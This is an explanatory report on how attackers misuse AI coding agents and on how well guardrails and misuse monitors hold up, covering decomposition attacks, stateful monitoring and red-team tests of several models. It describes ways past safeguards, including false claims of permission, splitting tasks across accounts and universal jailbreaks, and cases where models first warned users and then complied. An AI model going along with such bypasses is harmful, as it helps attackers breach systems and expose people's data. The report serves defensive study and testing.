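Anthropic believes that GTG-50029, by contrast, was a single French-speaking activist. In the spring of 2026, this person targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked. The stolen material included party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, some of which listed people's political opinions. The activist combined this with data from older breaches and published a service on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people associated with the targeted movement. Anthropic attributes the entire platform to this one person, who used stolen access keys and so paid nothing for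 the AI.

The activist also avoided much of the work that GTG-1002's operators had to do. In 2025, Klein had called the framework the hardest part to build. By 2026, people could download public frameworks that did much of the same job, and GTG-50029 used one. This partly supports the claim about orchestration, but it also suggests that having a framework may not distinguish the most dangerous attackers for long, since others can download one too.

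People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, such as whom to attack and how to profit. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases. A guardrail that detected only agents working alone would have missed those cases.

Most of the attacks relied on familiar methods. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and likewise finds that attackers mainly use AI to speed up what they already do, and rarely for novel attacks. Anthropic describes one exception, a Chinese-speaking group with two undergraduates among its operators, whose agents found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. The reliance on familiar methods complicates guardrails because many of these methods also have legitimate uses.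 Developers can block the search for new flaws in hardened systems without affecting many customers, but blocking routine scanning and scripting would affect a great many.

All the cyber cases in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which are more capable and have stricter guardrails. This could mean that the stricter guardrails work, that attackers found the older models good enough, or that Anthropic missed misuse of the newer ones. There was also less time for the newer models to be misused, since the period the report covers began months before the first Mythos model appeared.

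### Logs from the attackers' own machines

Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the network equipment company Cisco, has evidence that doesn't depend on a developer noticing misuse. Coding agents keep a record of what users type, and the record stays on the user's computer. Talos collected such records from computers that attackers had used, covering products from several companies, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cursor. Biasini and five colleagues report the findings in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026).

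In these cases, users usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. This was true across products, and no sophisticated attempts to trick the models were seen. Attackers without state backing could therefore use a false identity as GTG-1002 did. Making such a claim takes almost no effort and no knowledge of how guardrails work, so the guardrails in these cases barely made attacks harder.

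Refusals did little to stop attackers. One person whose request was refused switched to a model without guardrails and completed the task there. Another ran a distributed denial-of-service operation, which floods websites with traffic until they stop working. The model eventually refused, but only after it had helped build the software. An agent that works through a project over many steps can produce most of what an attacker needs before anything in the conversation looks bad enough to refuse.

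This seems to conflict with the tests by Saebo and colleagues, in which several closed models refused every request for a proof of concept. The tests and Talos's records probably cover different kinds of request. Much of what Talos saw was developing software and running criminal campaigns, which are harder for a filter to recognise by type. Talos had also been collecting the records for some time, so some may predate the stricter filters.

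Biasini appears to disagree with Anthropic about skill. His team at Talos found that an attacker's existing ability largely determined what they could achieve. Beginners produced malicious software that worked but did little, and they couldn't improve it, while experts got impressive results. Part of the disagreement may come from what each side measured. Guru and colleagues' score reflects how worrying a person's use of the model is, including harm that has not happened yet, while Talos looked at the quality of what people built. A beginner can get a lot of help and still build something poor. But GTG-50029 suggests that a single motivated person can now do serious damage, which Anthropic attributes to AI rather than unusual expertise. The published evidence doesn't settle how much a complete beginner could do.

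In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Biasini said it was hard to see how developers could support legitimate testers and keep out criminals who want to do the same things, and he offered no solution. He also noted that a security team in the middle of an emergency needs a model that won't refuse to help.

### The cases nobody caught

Developers can only publish the misuse they detect, and they usually publish only some of it. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but they also cover only people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

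We therefore can't tell from the number of bans what share of misuse goes undetected. If Anthropic banned 832 people for misusing Claude in some period, and they were 90% of everyone who misused it, the total would be about 920. If they were 10%, it would be 8,320. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or both. Published cases are also likely to be a skewed sample, and may make attackers seem easier to detect than they are. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 because its activity was sustained, so a patient attacker who made a few requests a day would be less likely to appear in any report.

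People outside the AI companies can help uncover attacks. In February 2026, Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, reported that an unknown person had used Claude to break into Mexican government networks. Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, relays Gambit's finding that Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on the networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. According to Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI said that it had banned accounts belonging to the same attacker and that it valued Gambit's outreach.

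Another case came to light because the attackers left a server exposed to the internet. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) describes how Talos examined 6,360 files from the server and judged that AI had probably helped create at least 209. The files listed or recorded scans of more than 650,000 systems around the world, though Talos found much less evidence of successful break-ins. An attacker can evidently use AI on a large scale without achieving much, and a developer that counted only successful attacks would miss most of this activity.

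With enough such cases, researchers could estimate the detection rate by asking developers how many of the attackers they had caught before anyone told them. Developers would have to disclose when they first noticed each account and which accounts they never noticed. The estimate would still leave out attackers who hide equally well from everyone.

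## Can a guardrail recognise an attack spread over many requests?

A guardrail can often recognise an attack spread over many requests if the developer can tell that the requests belong together. Otherwise, even a guardrail that assesses each request perfectly has to either let most such attacks through or refuse a good deal of legitimate work. The attackers we know about have usually left something that connected their requests, but we are less likely to know about those who didn't.

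### Why judging each request better doesn't solve the problem

Task splitting, which research papers call decomposition, works because harm can come from combining answers that are each harmless. Suppose a prohibited task needs four pieces of code, each of which thousands of programmers request for ordinary reasons. No single answer is or should be prohibited, because the harm arises only when one person with a bad purpose has all four pieces.

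A stateless monitor evaluates each request separately, so however accurate it is, it has to treat identical requests from an attacker and an ordinary programmer the same way. If an attacker splits an attack into individually harmless requests, a better classifier would only assign each one a higher probability of being harmless.

Developers can't fix task splitting the way they fix a jailbreak, by training the model or a classifier on the failure, because they consider each individual answer in a split task acceptable.

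Not every attack can be split in this way. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse a task only if the service refuses the whole task, the attacker's own model can't complete it unaided, and the service ought to allow each piece when a stranger asks for it. If one necessary piece is objectionable in itself, a classifier that judges single requests can block it and stop the attack. If the attacker's own model can complete the whole task, the guarded model provides no uplift.

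### How much attackers gain by splitting a task

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, were among the first to measure how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task over many requests. They wanted questions that a strong model refuses and a weak model gets wrong, because an attacker has little reason to split any others. They generated thousands of candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and 15 in cybersecurity. The attacker in their test could use both a weak model without guardrails and a strong model with them. They measured uplift as the share of questions the attacker got right with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model got right alone.

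Task splitting helped most against models with the strictest refusals. When asked the biology questions directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly, mostly because it refused. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and splitting raised it to about 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the questions correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked slightly better than splitting against it.

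The gain was smaller for cybersecurity. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the models refusing fewer of the unsplit cyber questions, which left fewer refusals for splitting to overcome. With only 15 questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

That reason for a smaller gain has probably weakened, because developers now refuse many more cyber requests outright. Another difference is that the 2025 questions tested knowledge, whereas agents can carry out the work. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, shared files and a messaging system. Each agent received every task both whole and in pieces, and the researchers cleared the conversation between pieces.

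Six of the seven agents refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the whole tasks but between 5.5% and 16.6% of the split ones, even though refusing any single piece counted as refusing the task. These six fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole tasks and between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split ones. When an agent failed at a split task, it had usually made a mistake rather than refused. The seventh agent, a small open-weight model, refused few tasks of either kind. A weak model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks, so an attacker could not have used that instead.

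Nearly half of the tasks concern financial crime or tampering with audit records, so these figures come only partly from tests of hacking. Kothamasu and colleagues also took away the agents' history, so they measured how agents behave without it. A developer reviewing the account's full activity might still have noticed some of these attacks.

People who lack technical skill may gain less than such results suggest. *Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) tested ten models from mid-2025 on eight offensive cyber tasks that a beginner might attempt. The models rarely refused when the requests came step by step, even though they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. In a study with 38 novices, participants who had code from the models got 0.88 steps further on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis,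 which compared effects across the eight tasks, also found a gain, but it was not statistically significant. The gain is modest, but these participants had code from last year's models, and an agent can now carry out many of the steps itself.

### Checking each step the agent takes

The purpose of an agent's work can become clearer as it proceeds, even if the original request revealed little. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine coding agents on about 2,200 requests that never mention a harmful purpose but would have a harmful result. The requests describe technical operations that could each be legitimate, so an agent has to work out what they would lead to.

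Checking every step caught significantly more of these cases than relying on the agent to refuse the initial prompt, but it still missed a non-trivial share. The agents' performance also varied widely between areas of cybersecurity, so a developer can't assume that an agent that does well in one area will do so in another.

Xu and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive alternative, in which the agent works through its likely actions and their consequences before doing anything. This recovered a meaningful part of the improvement. Such a dry run can also flag a problem before the agent takes any steps, whereas a check on step thirty can't undo the first twenty-nine.

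Both methods depend on having the whole job in one place. If an attacker splits the work across separate conversations, a check on each step examines only a fragment of the job, and a dry run simulates only that fragment.

### Grouping requests that belong together

Stateful monitoring judges a request together with earlier ones. The easiest way to choose the earlier requests is to take those from the same account. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) explains why monitoring needs to be stateful: "The agent is stateless between conversations, but the attacker is not." The paper's system keeps a compact record of the relevant capabilities each user has gained across conversations. A detector judges that record instead of rereading every conversation, which would be expensive and would mostly turn up nothing.

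Brown and colleagues had tested a similar idea in their 2025 benchmark. Their monitor stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious past requests, and a language model reads them together. They report its accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The stored history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a fairly large open-weight model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a much smaller model that they had trained specially for the task. A history apparently doesn't help much if the model can't reason about how the requests fit together.

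Developers have begun to do this. OpenAI improved how its guardrails handle context across conversations before it released Astra. It also widened the context that its monitoring covers for users it considers high risk.

An attacker with several accounts makes grouping harder, but the developer can still look for requests that resemble one another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in real time (Davis Brown led both this work and the 2025 benchmark). It works in four steps:

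1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts have similar lists.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters and adds the conversation to the nearest one, or starts a new cluster if none is close.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or if moderately suspicious conversations have built up in the cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the request.

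Comparing a request with a limited number of cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation, so the check adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

The researchers split each simulated attack among accounts and hid it in harmless traffic. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their new monitor caught between 81.1% and 87.2% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at a similar rate of wrongful refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, both with a wrongful refusal rate of 1.47%. The new monitor also caught attacks earlier, which matters if the later stages do the damage.

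This is an improvement, but detecting attacks in real traffic is harder. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, an error rate of 1.47% would mean wrongly refusing something in 14,700 of them. Attackers also presumably account for far fewer than one in a hundred conversations, and Brown and colleagues report that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

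The harmless traffic in this test was also fairly easy to tell apart from the attacks. It was ordinary programming and web browsing, while the attacks were exercises from hacking competitions and similar sources, which the researchers treated as prohibited for the test. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would block penetration testers, whose work looks much more like an attack.

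In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and assumed that the developer has no reliable information about accounts. Their system learns to place the pieces of a harmful task near one another even when their wording has little in common. It detected more than 76% of malicious tasks with a false positive rate below 0.2%. Despite these results, a developer probably can't do without identities altogether. Bowen Sun, TwinGate's lead author, and another group of colleagues explained why in the analysis of unlinkable identities, which they published in August.

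### Two situations that look identical

Sun and colleagues asked what the best possible monitor could do if the service can't link all of an attacker's accounts. Their ideal monitor has unlimited computing power and a record of every request sent so far. It also has exact information about which requests the service can link through accounts, timing and network routes, and about what each answer would enable someone to do. It lacks only information about who will combine the answers.

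Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a prohibited task. One attacker may control all three accounts and plan to combine the answers, or three strangers may each want one piece for their own work. The accounts, the requests and the order of the requests are the same in both cases, so any monitor has to make the same decisions. If it allows all three requests, its records cannot show whether it helped an attacker or served three honest customers.

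Further analysis of the same requests doesn't help distinguish the two situations. Draft answers, classifier scores and the model's internal activations are the same in both, because the developer computes them from identical requests. These signals can help a monitor identify what a request is for, but the ideal monitor already has that information.

A developer can still stop an attack that it can't identify, by refusing one necessary piece to everyone. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want. If 10 honest users ask for A, 40 for B and 200 for C, then refusing A to everyone stops the attack and turns away 10 honest requests. Let T be the total of these minimum costs over all the tasks that the developer wants to prevent, and let h be the number of honest requests it is willing to refuse. Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers get one attempt at each piece,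 and honest and malicious requests for a piece are indistinguishable, then the best achievable result is

share of attacks that succeed = 1 − h/T

for any h up to T. This share is for whichever task the monitor protects least well. The attacker's request could be any of the requests for that piece, so a developer that will pay only a tenth of the full cost can stop only a tenth of the attacks.

A guardrail has a much better chance of recognising an attack spread over many requests if it can recognise honest users. Suppose the people who request one piece of an attack for ordinary reasons use long-standing accounts, while the attacker uses a new one. The developer can then allow the long-standing accounts and refuse the new one, with little effect on honest users. But if honest users also arrive through new accounts, an account's age no longer helps to identify the attacker. The result therefore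 depends on how legitimate requests are grouped into accounts, which is determined by the developer's customers rather than its attackers. A company that serves mostly established businesses is probably in a better position than one that offers a free chatbot to anyone with an email address.

Repeated attempts make the result worse for the developer, even where honest users are easy to recognise.

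### How ten policies did in practice

Sun and colleagues then built a test to match these assumptions. They started with 500 synthetic cyber programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. They used nine to develop the method and screened the other 491. In 262 of these, two commercial models refused the whole task, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it, and the separate answers worked when combined. The main test uses the 91 tasks for which they had enough comparable honest requests.

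Those 91 tasks require 365 pieces, which the researchers matched with 11,393 benign requests for the same functionality. A request counted as a match only if the code it produced passed the same automatic tests as the attacker's. Earlier studies mostly lacked this comparison between attackers and honest people who want exactly the same thing. The researchers also assembled 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real chatbot conversations, as background traffic.

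A policy was acceptable only if it wrongly blocked at most 1% of the matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of the background requests. The researchers set each policy's threshold on one group of tasks and tested it on others.

The researchers first calculated what the ideal monitor could achieve. If every honest job arrived through a new account, stopping all the attacks would mean refusing 1,998 of the 11,393 matched requests, or 17.5%. With refusals capped at 1%, about 94% of attacks on the least protected task would succeed. If honest requests for each piece came through one stable, recognisable group, stopping every attack would mean refusing only about 0.8%, which is within the cap. They also simulated many groupings between these extremes. At a 1% cap, the median success rate for attackers was about 80%, and in nine out of ten cases it fell between 36% and 91%.

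They then tested ten policies. One was no defence, and eight were monitors that a developer could build, including TwinGate and an adaptation of the clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues. The tenth was given the exact list of what each request provides, which a real monitor would not have. The table shows the main results for a single attempt and includes an imaginary monitor given both that list and the identity of whoever combines the answers.

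| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Summary of related earlier requests, judged by a model | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Matching requests to known pieces and counting them | 93.9% | 1.4% (over the cap) |
| Exact list of pieces, counted across all users | 0% | 22.3% (over the cap) |
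| Exact list of pieces, counted for each linked group | 100% | 0% |
| Imaginary monitor that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Each of the ten policies either exceeded a cap or stopped fewer than 3% of the attacks. On 11 further families of tasks that the researchers had kept out of the defences' development, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed.

Five of the eight scoring methods separated pieces of an attack from background traffic very well, with AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99, so misunderstanding the requests doesn't explain why the monitors failed. The methods did little better than guessing at separating the attackers' requests from the matched benign ones, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.54 once a shared opening was deleted from the benign requests. That opening, 162 characters left over from how the researchers had produced the requests, had made several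 methods seem able to tell the two apart at first.

TwinGate's result looks very different from its earlier one. The settings that met both caps blocked nothing, and those that met only the cap on matched requests blocked between 43% and 63% of background traffic. The change of subject may explain some of the difference, since the researchers used the published version without retraining it for these tasks. Still, a monitor that compares only the content of requests cannot tell an attacker from an honest user if both want the same piece of code.

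The experiments are weaker evidence of what a leading AI company could build than the theorem is. To keep costs down, all the policies with a language model as judge used the same small model, with two billion parameters. A better judge would probably come closer to the ideal monitor's results, but it couldn't exceed them.

### How far the theorem reaches

The 1% cap is stricter than developers' own standards, as the safety margin on Claude Fable 5 and the blanket refusals in the tests by Saebo and colleagues show. A developer might therefore accept refusing 17.5% of matched requests to stop every split attack on its list. If matched requests were 1% of all honest traffic, the developer would be refusing about 0.18% of honest requests.

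Refusing individual pieces of an attack would work only for attacks the developer had thought of in advance, since the guardrail has to know which pieces to refuse. It would also repeatedly block people who need those pieces for honest work. But the option means that defence is still possible despite the theorem, and that developers can choose how much honest work to refuse.

The theorem also applies only where every piece is acceptable by itself. Of the 491 tasks screened, 229 failed to qualify because some of the pieces didn't work or didn't fit together. Nobody has published an estimate of how many real intrusions could be divided into pieces that all look harmless. The test tasks were small programs with two to six parts, and an attack on a company's live network is much harder to divide cleanly.

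Another assumption is that the service can't link the attacker's identities. Real attackers often haven't been careful enough to prevent this, or haven't needed to be. Anthropic connected the accounts behind GTG-1002, and in its study of banned users, the typical account had used enough attack techniques that a monitor reading the account's whole history would have plenty of evidence. Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that extra accounts require effort and money, and that creating and switching between them can itself look unusual.

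There is also some experimental evidence that people reuse attacks. Brown and colleagues had six testers attack their clustering monitor for two months, with full access to its workings. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers tried variants of the same attack even after changing accounts. This gave the monitor several similar conversations to compare. The researchers still conclude that a determined attacker can hide evidence and complete part of a task.

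The evidence about real attackers can show that linking accounts often works, but not how often it fails, because people who successfully kept their accounts separate would be missing from it. An account also doesn't always lead back to the person using it, as in the case of GTG-50029, the activist who used stolen access keys.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the developer has no evidence beyond the requests and what it can compute from them. Sun and colleagues explicitly exclude trustworthy records of what an agent did, which could reveal connections that the requests conceal. If agents on several accounts all work on the same company's server, for example, the records would show that they share a target, whereas three requests for generic code have no target in common. Such records don't help when a model only writes code and the user runs it elsewhere, which is the situation the researchers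 tested.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work, some of which contained split tasks. On the split tasks, monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.95.

The monitors were much worse at raising the alarm at the right time, and all of them did poorly. The researchers counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the attack. For a typical split task, this window was ten messages long. An alarm before the window interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong, and one after it may come too late to stop data being stolen.

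Pramod and colleagues also allowed false alarms on up to 10% of harmless transcripts, ten times the cap that Sun and colleagues set for matched requests. A language model wrote the agents' side of the split-task transcripts and simulated the output of their tools, so monitors may do better or worse on real records. Each transcript also contained a whole attack, so the benchmark supports using action records within one conversation, but it is still unclear how well monitors could use them to connect separate accounts.

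### The privacy cost of linking histories

To connect requests, a developer has to store them or something derived from them. The monitor from the 2025 benchmark stores up to 30 suspicious-looking requests for each user. TwinGate doesn't use identities, but it still has to keep a searchable history of everyone's requests.

Almost all of the people in these histories are honest. In the clustering design, an honest user's conversation can become evidence in a decision about a stranger just because the two conversations are similar. Security professionals have particular reason to worry, because their requests are more likely to look suspicious and a monitor would therefore keep more of them. Those requests may also describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, which an attacker who stole the stored data could use to break in.

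Developers face a difficult choice about how long to keep the histories. A monitor can only connect requests the developer still has, so catching a campaign that lasts six months means keeping six months of requests from everyone who might be part of it. A developer that promises not to retain a customer's requests can't monitor that customer this way.

Linking accounts is a further intrusion. Someone may have separate work and personal accounts because they don't want the two connected. Links can also be wrong, and Sun and colleagues note that merging the requests of unrelated users can make harmless work look like an attack. Thirty students doing the same security exercise on a shared university network might look like one person with thirty accounts.

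Stronger proof of identity would make it easier to link requests to the same person reliably, but it would exclude people who can't provide it or who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers might one day rely on the identity checks that banks already carry out. Developers would then have less need to guess from timing and network data which requests come from the same person, but each user's history would be attached to a real name.

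Developers can limit the harm to privacy by collecting less. They can keep compact records, as Magnet does, or reserve the widest monitoring for accounts that already look risky, as OpenAI does. But an attacker whose requests all look innocent may never be flagged as risky. Sun and colleagues also list privacy-preserving credentials as a possible remedy, though they did not test them. These could in principle let someone prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are.

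## How well do current guardrails hold up under testing?

The guardrails on the newest models stop nearly every known attack and are much harder to get past than those on models released a few months earlier. Skilled testers given a few days have still usually got something through, though often not enough to complete an attack. Most of the evidence comes from developers, who also published most of the results we have from outside testers.

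### What testers measure

Testing a guardrail usually means red-teaming it, or attacking it, with the developer's agreement, to find its weaknesses. The simplest result to report is a refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the system turns down. Testers can easily measure it again on the next model, but a guardrail that refused everything would score 100%, so the rate means little unless they also measure over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complained after Claude Fable 5's launch in June 2026 that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post.

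Testers also count jailbreaks. A task-specific jailbreak gets the model to complete one prohibited task, so the attacker must find another for the next task. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous because it can work at every stage of an attack.

Developers expect some jailbreaks to exist, so how long it takes to find one is often more informative than whether anyone succeeded. Anthropic gives a rough standard in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, where it expects its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That would deter most people, but a state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 could easily spend a week on an attack.

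Long agent sessions need their own tests, because a guardrail gets many chances to detect a long attack. If it independently had a 5% chance of catching each step, a 50-step attack would finish uninterrupted only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). A jailbreak that gets a model to answer one question may therefore be useless for a whole intrusion. But the guardrail may also catch the attack late. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the public test of exploit writing, the guardrails flagged 407 of 410 sessions, after 27 turns on average.

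### Six hours for GPT-5.5

The clearest failure in a published test was that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. AISI's researchers are specialists, so most attackers would probably need longer, but six hours of specialist work is not expensive.

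After the original guardrails failed this test, OpenAI updated them several times. AISI could not verify how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI had deployed. For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI added the classifiers that work on activations and improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks that its automated red-teaming had found.

### What testers got out of Fable 5

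Anthropic arranged more varied tests before it released Fable 5. Some testers attacked Fable 5, and others attacked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had very similar guardrails.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step agent work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
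| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar guardrails | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar guardrails | Two efforts of about five days each | A working attack on a Firefox flaw and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar guardrails | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | None |
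| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for each weakness they find. The public bug bounty has the most reassuring result in the table, with two successes in about 100,000 attempts, or one in 50,000. Both were on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. But Anthropic acknowledges that participants faced limits that a real attacker might not. They couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface that software developers use, or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The 1,000 hours figure is Anthropic's estimate of how long that many attempts would take.

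AISI and the unnamed partner both tested the final launch version on single harmful requests. The partner's known jailbreaks all failed, but AISI developed a new one that got answers within hours. This suggests that testing only known attacks can make a guardrail look much stronger than it would be against an attacker who develops new ones.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that had no refusal training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short cyber task, and it could back up and try again after a block. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 with its normal guardrails. For two later models, SC Media reports success rates of 56.6% against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5.

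Anthropic cautions that these tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the guardrails rather than a lack of ability. The simplicity of the tasks makes the 5.4% less alarming, because some of them had honest uses and an attacker would gain little from help with them. It also makes the drop from 56.6% weaker evidence about serious attacks. Anthropic said that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. Some of the drop probably comes from Fable 5's larger safety margin, since a guardrail that blocks more requests of every kind will block more attacks.

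Fallback usually sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so the guardrails on Fable 5 mainly keep users from the ability it has beyond Opus 4.8. That difference is large for some tasks. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, run without guardrails and without some of the browser's usual protections, the model underlying Fable 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. For a task as simple as encrypting files on a remote server, one of Anthropic's examples, the two models probably hardly differ.

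### Is it getting harder to break them?

AISI's two tests suggest that Fable 5's guardrails are harder to get past than GPT-5.5's. Its researchers got past GPT-5.5's guardrails completely in six hours, but had only partial success on Fable 5 after two or three days. AISI warns against this comparison in the statement that Anthropic published. The testing window was short, and AISI had to adapt its methods substantially to long agent tasks, so some of the time went into building the test. AISI was also still working on its attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought that a modified attack might succeed on complete tasks.

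In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days applying it to the guardrails built for Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, though it did get some answers to single requests and made limited progress with agents. This suggests that Fable 5's guardrails resist the attack better than those of the systems it had recently worked on, although five days is a short test and AISI's own staff might have done better with their own method.

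Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, suggests that the guardrails did not weaken as the model became more capable. In about 74 hours of testing and over 6,500 requests, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan got useful answers to two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions, both dual-use.

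Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. One involved finding and fixing a flaw, which Anthropic allows. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a less capable model had supplied critical parts.

Whether those four count as failures depends on how much uplift Fable 5.1 provided. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. But this is an expectation, not a result, and could be tested by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone. Kothamasu and colleagues included that comparison in their tests, and the weak model completed none of the whole tasks by itself. Their tasks were different, so this doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong, but it is a reason to run that test.

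Fable 5.1 also blocks significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5 did, yet it resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well. The developer seems to have reduced over-refusal without noticeably weakening the guardrails, which is better evidence of progress than a higher refusal rate would be.

### OpenAI's figures for Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that gets through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

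The fixed jailbreak tests favour the newer model, Astra. OpenAI explains in the Astra system card that it assembles these tests from prompts that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were bound to do badly, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much better Astra would do against attacks designed for it. As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model whose output it never used in training, so Astra can't have done well on those just by learning that attacker's habits.

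OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt to its answers over several turns. These attackers were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, and Astra again did better than earlier models. This result is more useful evidence than the one from the fixed set, because real attackers adapt too.

The fixed tests also leave out the classifiers that OpenAI uses in its products, so 8.5% is not the share of such attacks that would succeed against a customer's version. If the classifiers caught 90% of the attacks that got past the model, the share would be 0.85%. The real figure could be higher or lower. A prompt that gets past the model may be unusually likely to get past a classifier too, and OpenAI doesn't give a combined figure alongside the 91.5%. By December, Astra also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a figure for one model may not apply to the next.

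### Why these numbers can't be ranked

The figures for Anthropic's Fable 5 (5.4%) and OpenAI's Astra (8.5%) don't show which model is safer, because they come from different tests. Anthropic's figure is the share of tasks that an attacker with up to 400 turns completed against the whole system, while OpenAI's is the share of harmful responses in jailbreak tests of the model without its classifiers.

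The automated attacker completed 5.4% of its tasks against Fable 5, while participants in the public bounty succeeded in 0.002% of their attempts on a similar system. The first rate is about 2,700 times the second, mostly because the tests counted different things. Hundreds of failed turns followed by a success would count as one completed task in the first test, but could count as hundreds of failed attempts and one success in the second.

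Hours of testing are just as hard to compare. AISI has experienced staff and methods built over years, so an hour of its testing probably achieves far more than an hour of a typical bounty participant's. Testers also need to agree on what counts as a jailbreak. AISI reported one on Fable 5 once it had answers to single questions, whereas the bounty required a completed task.

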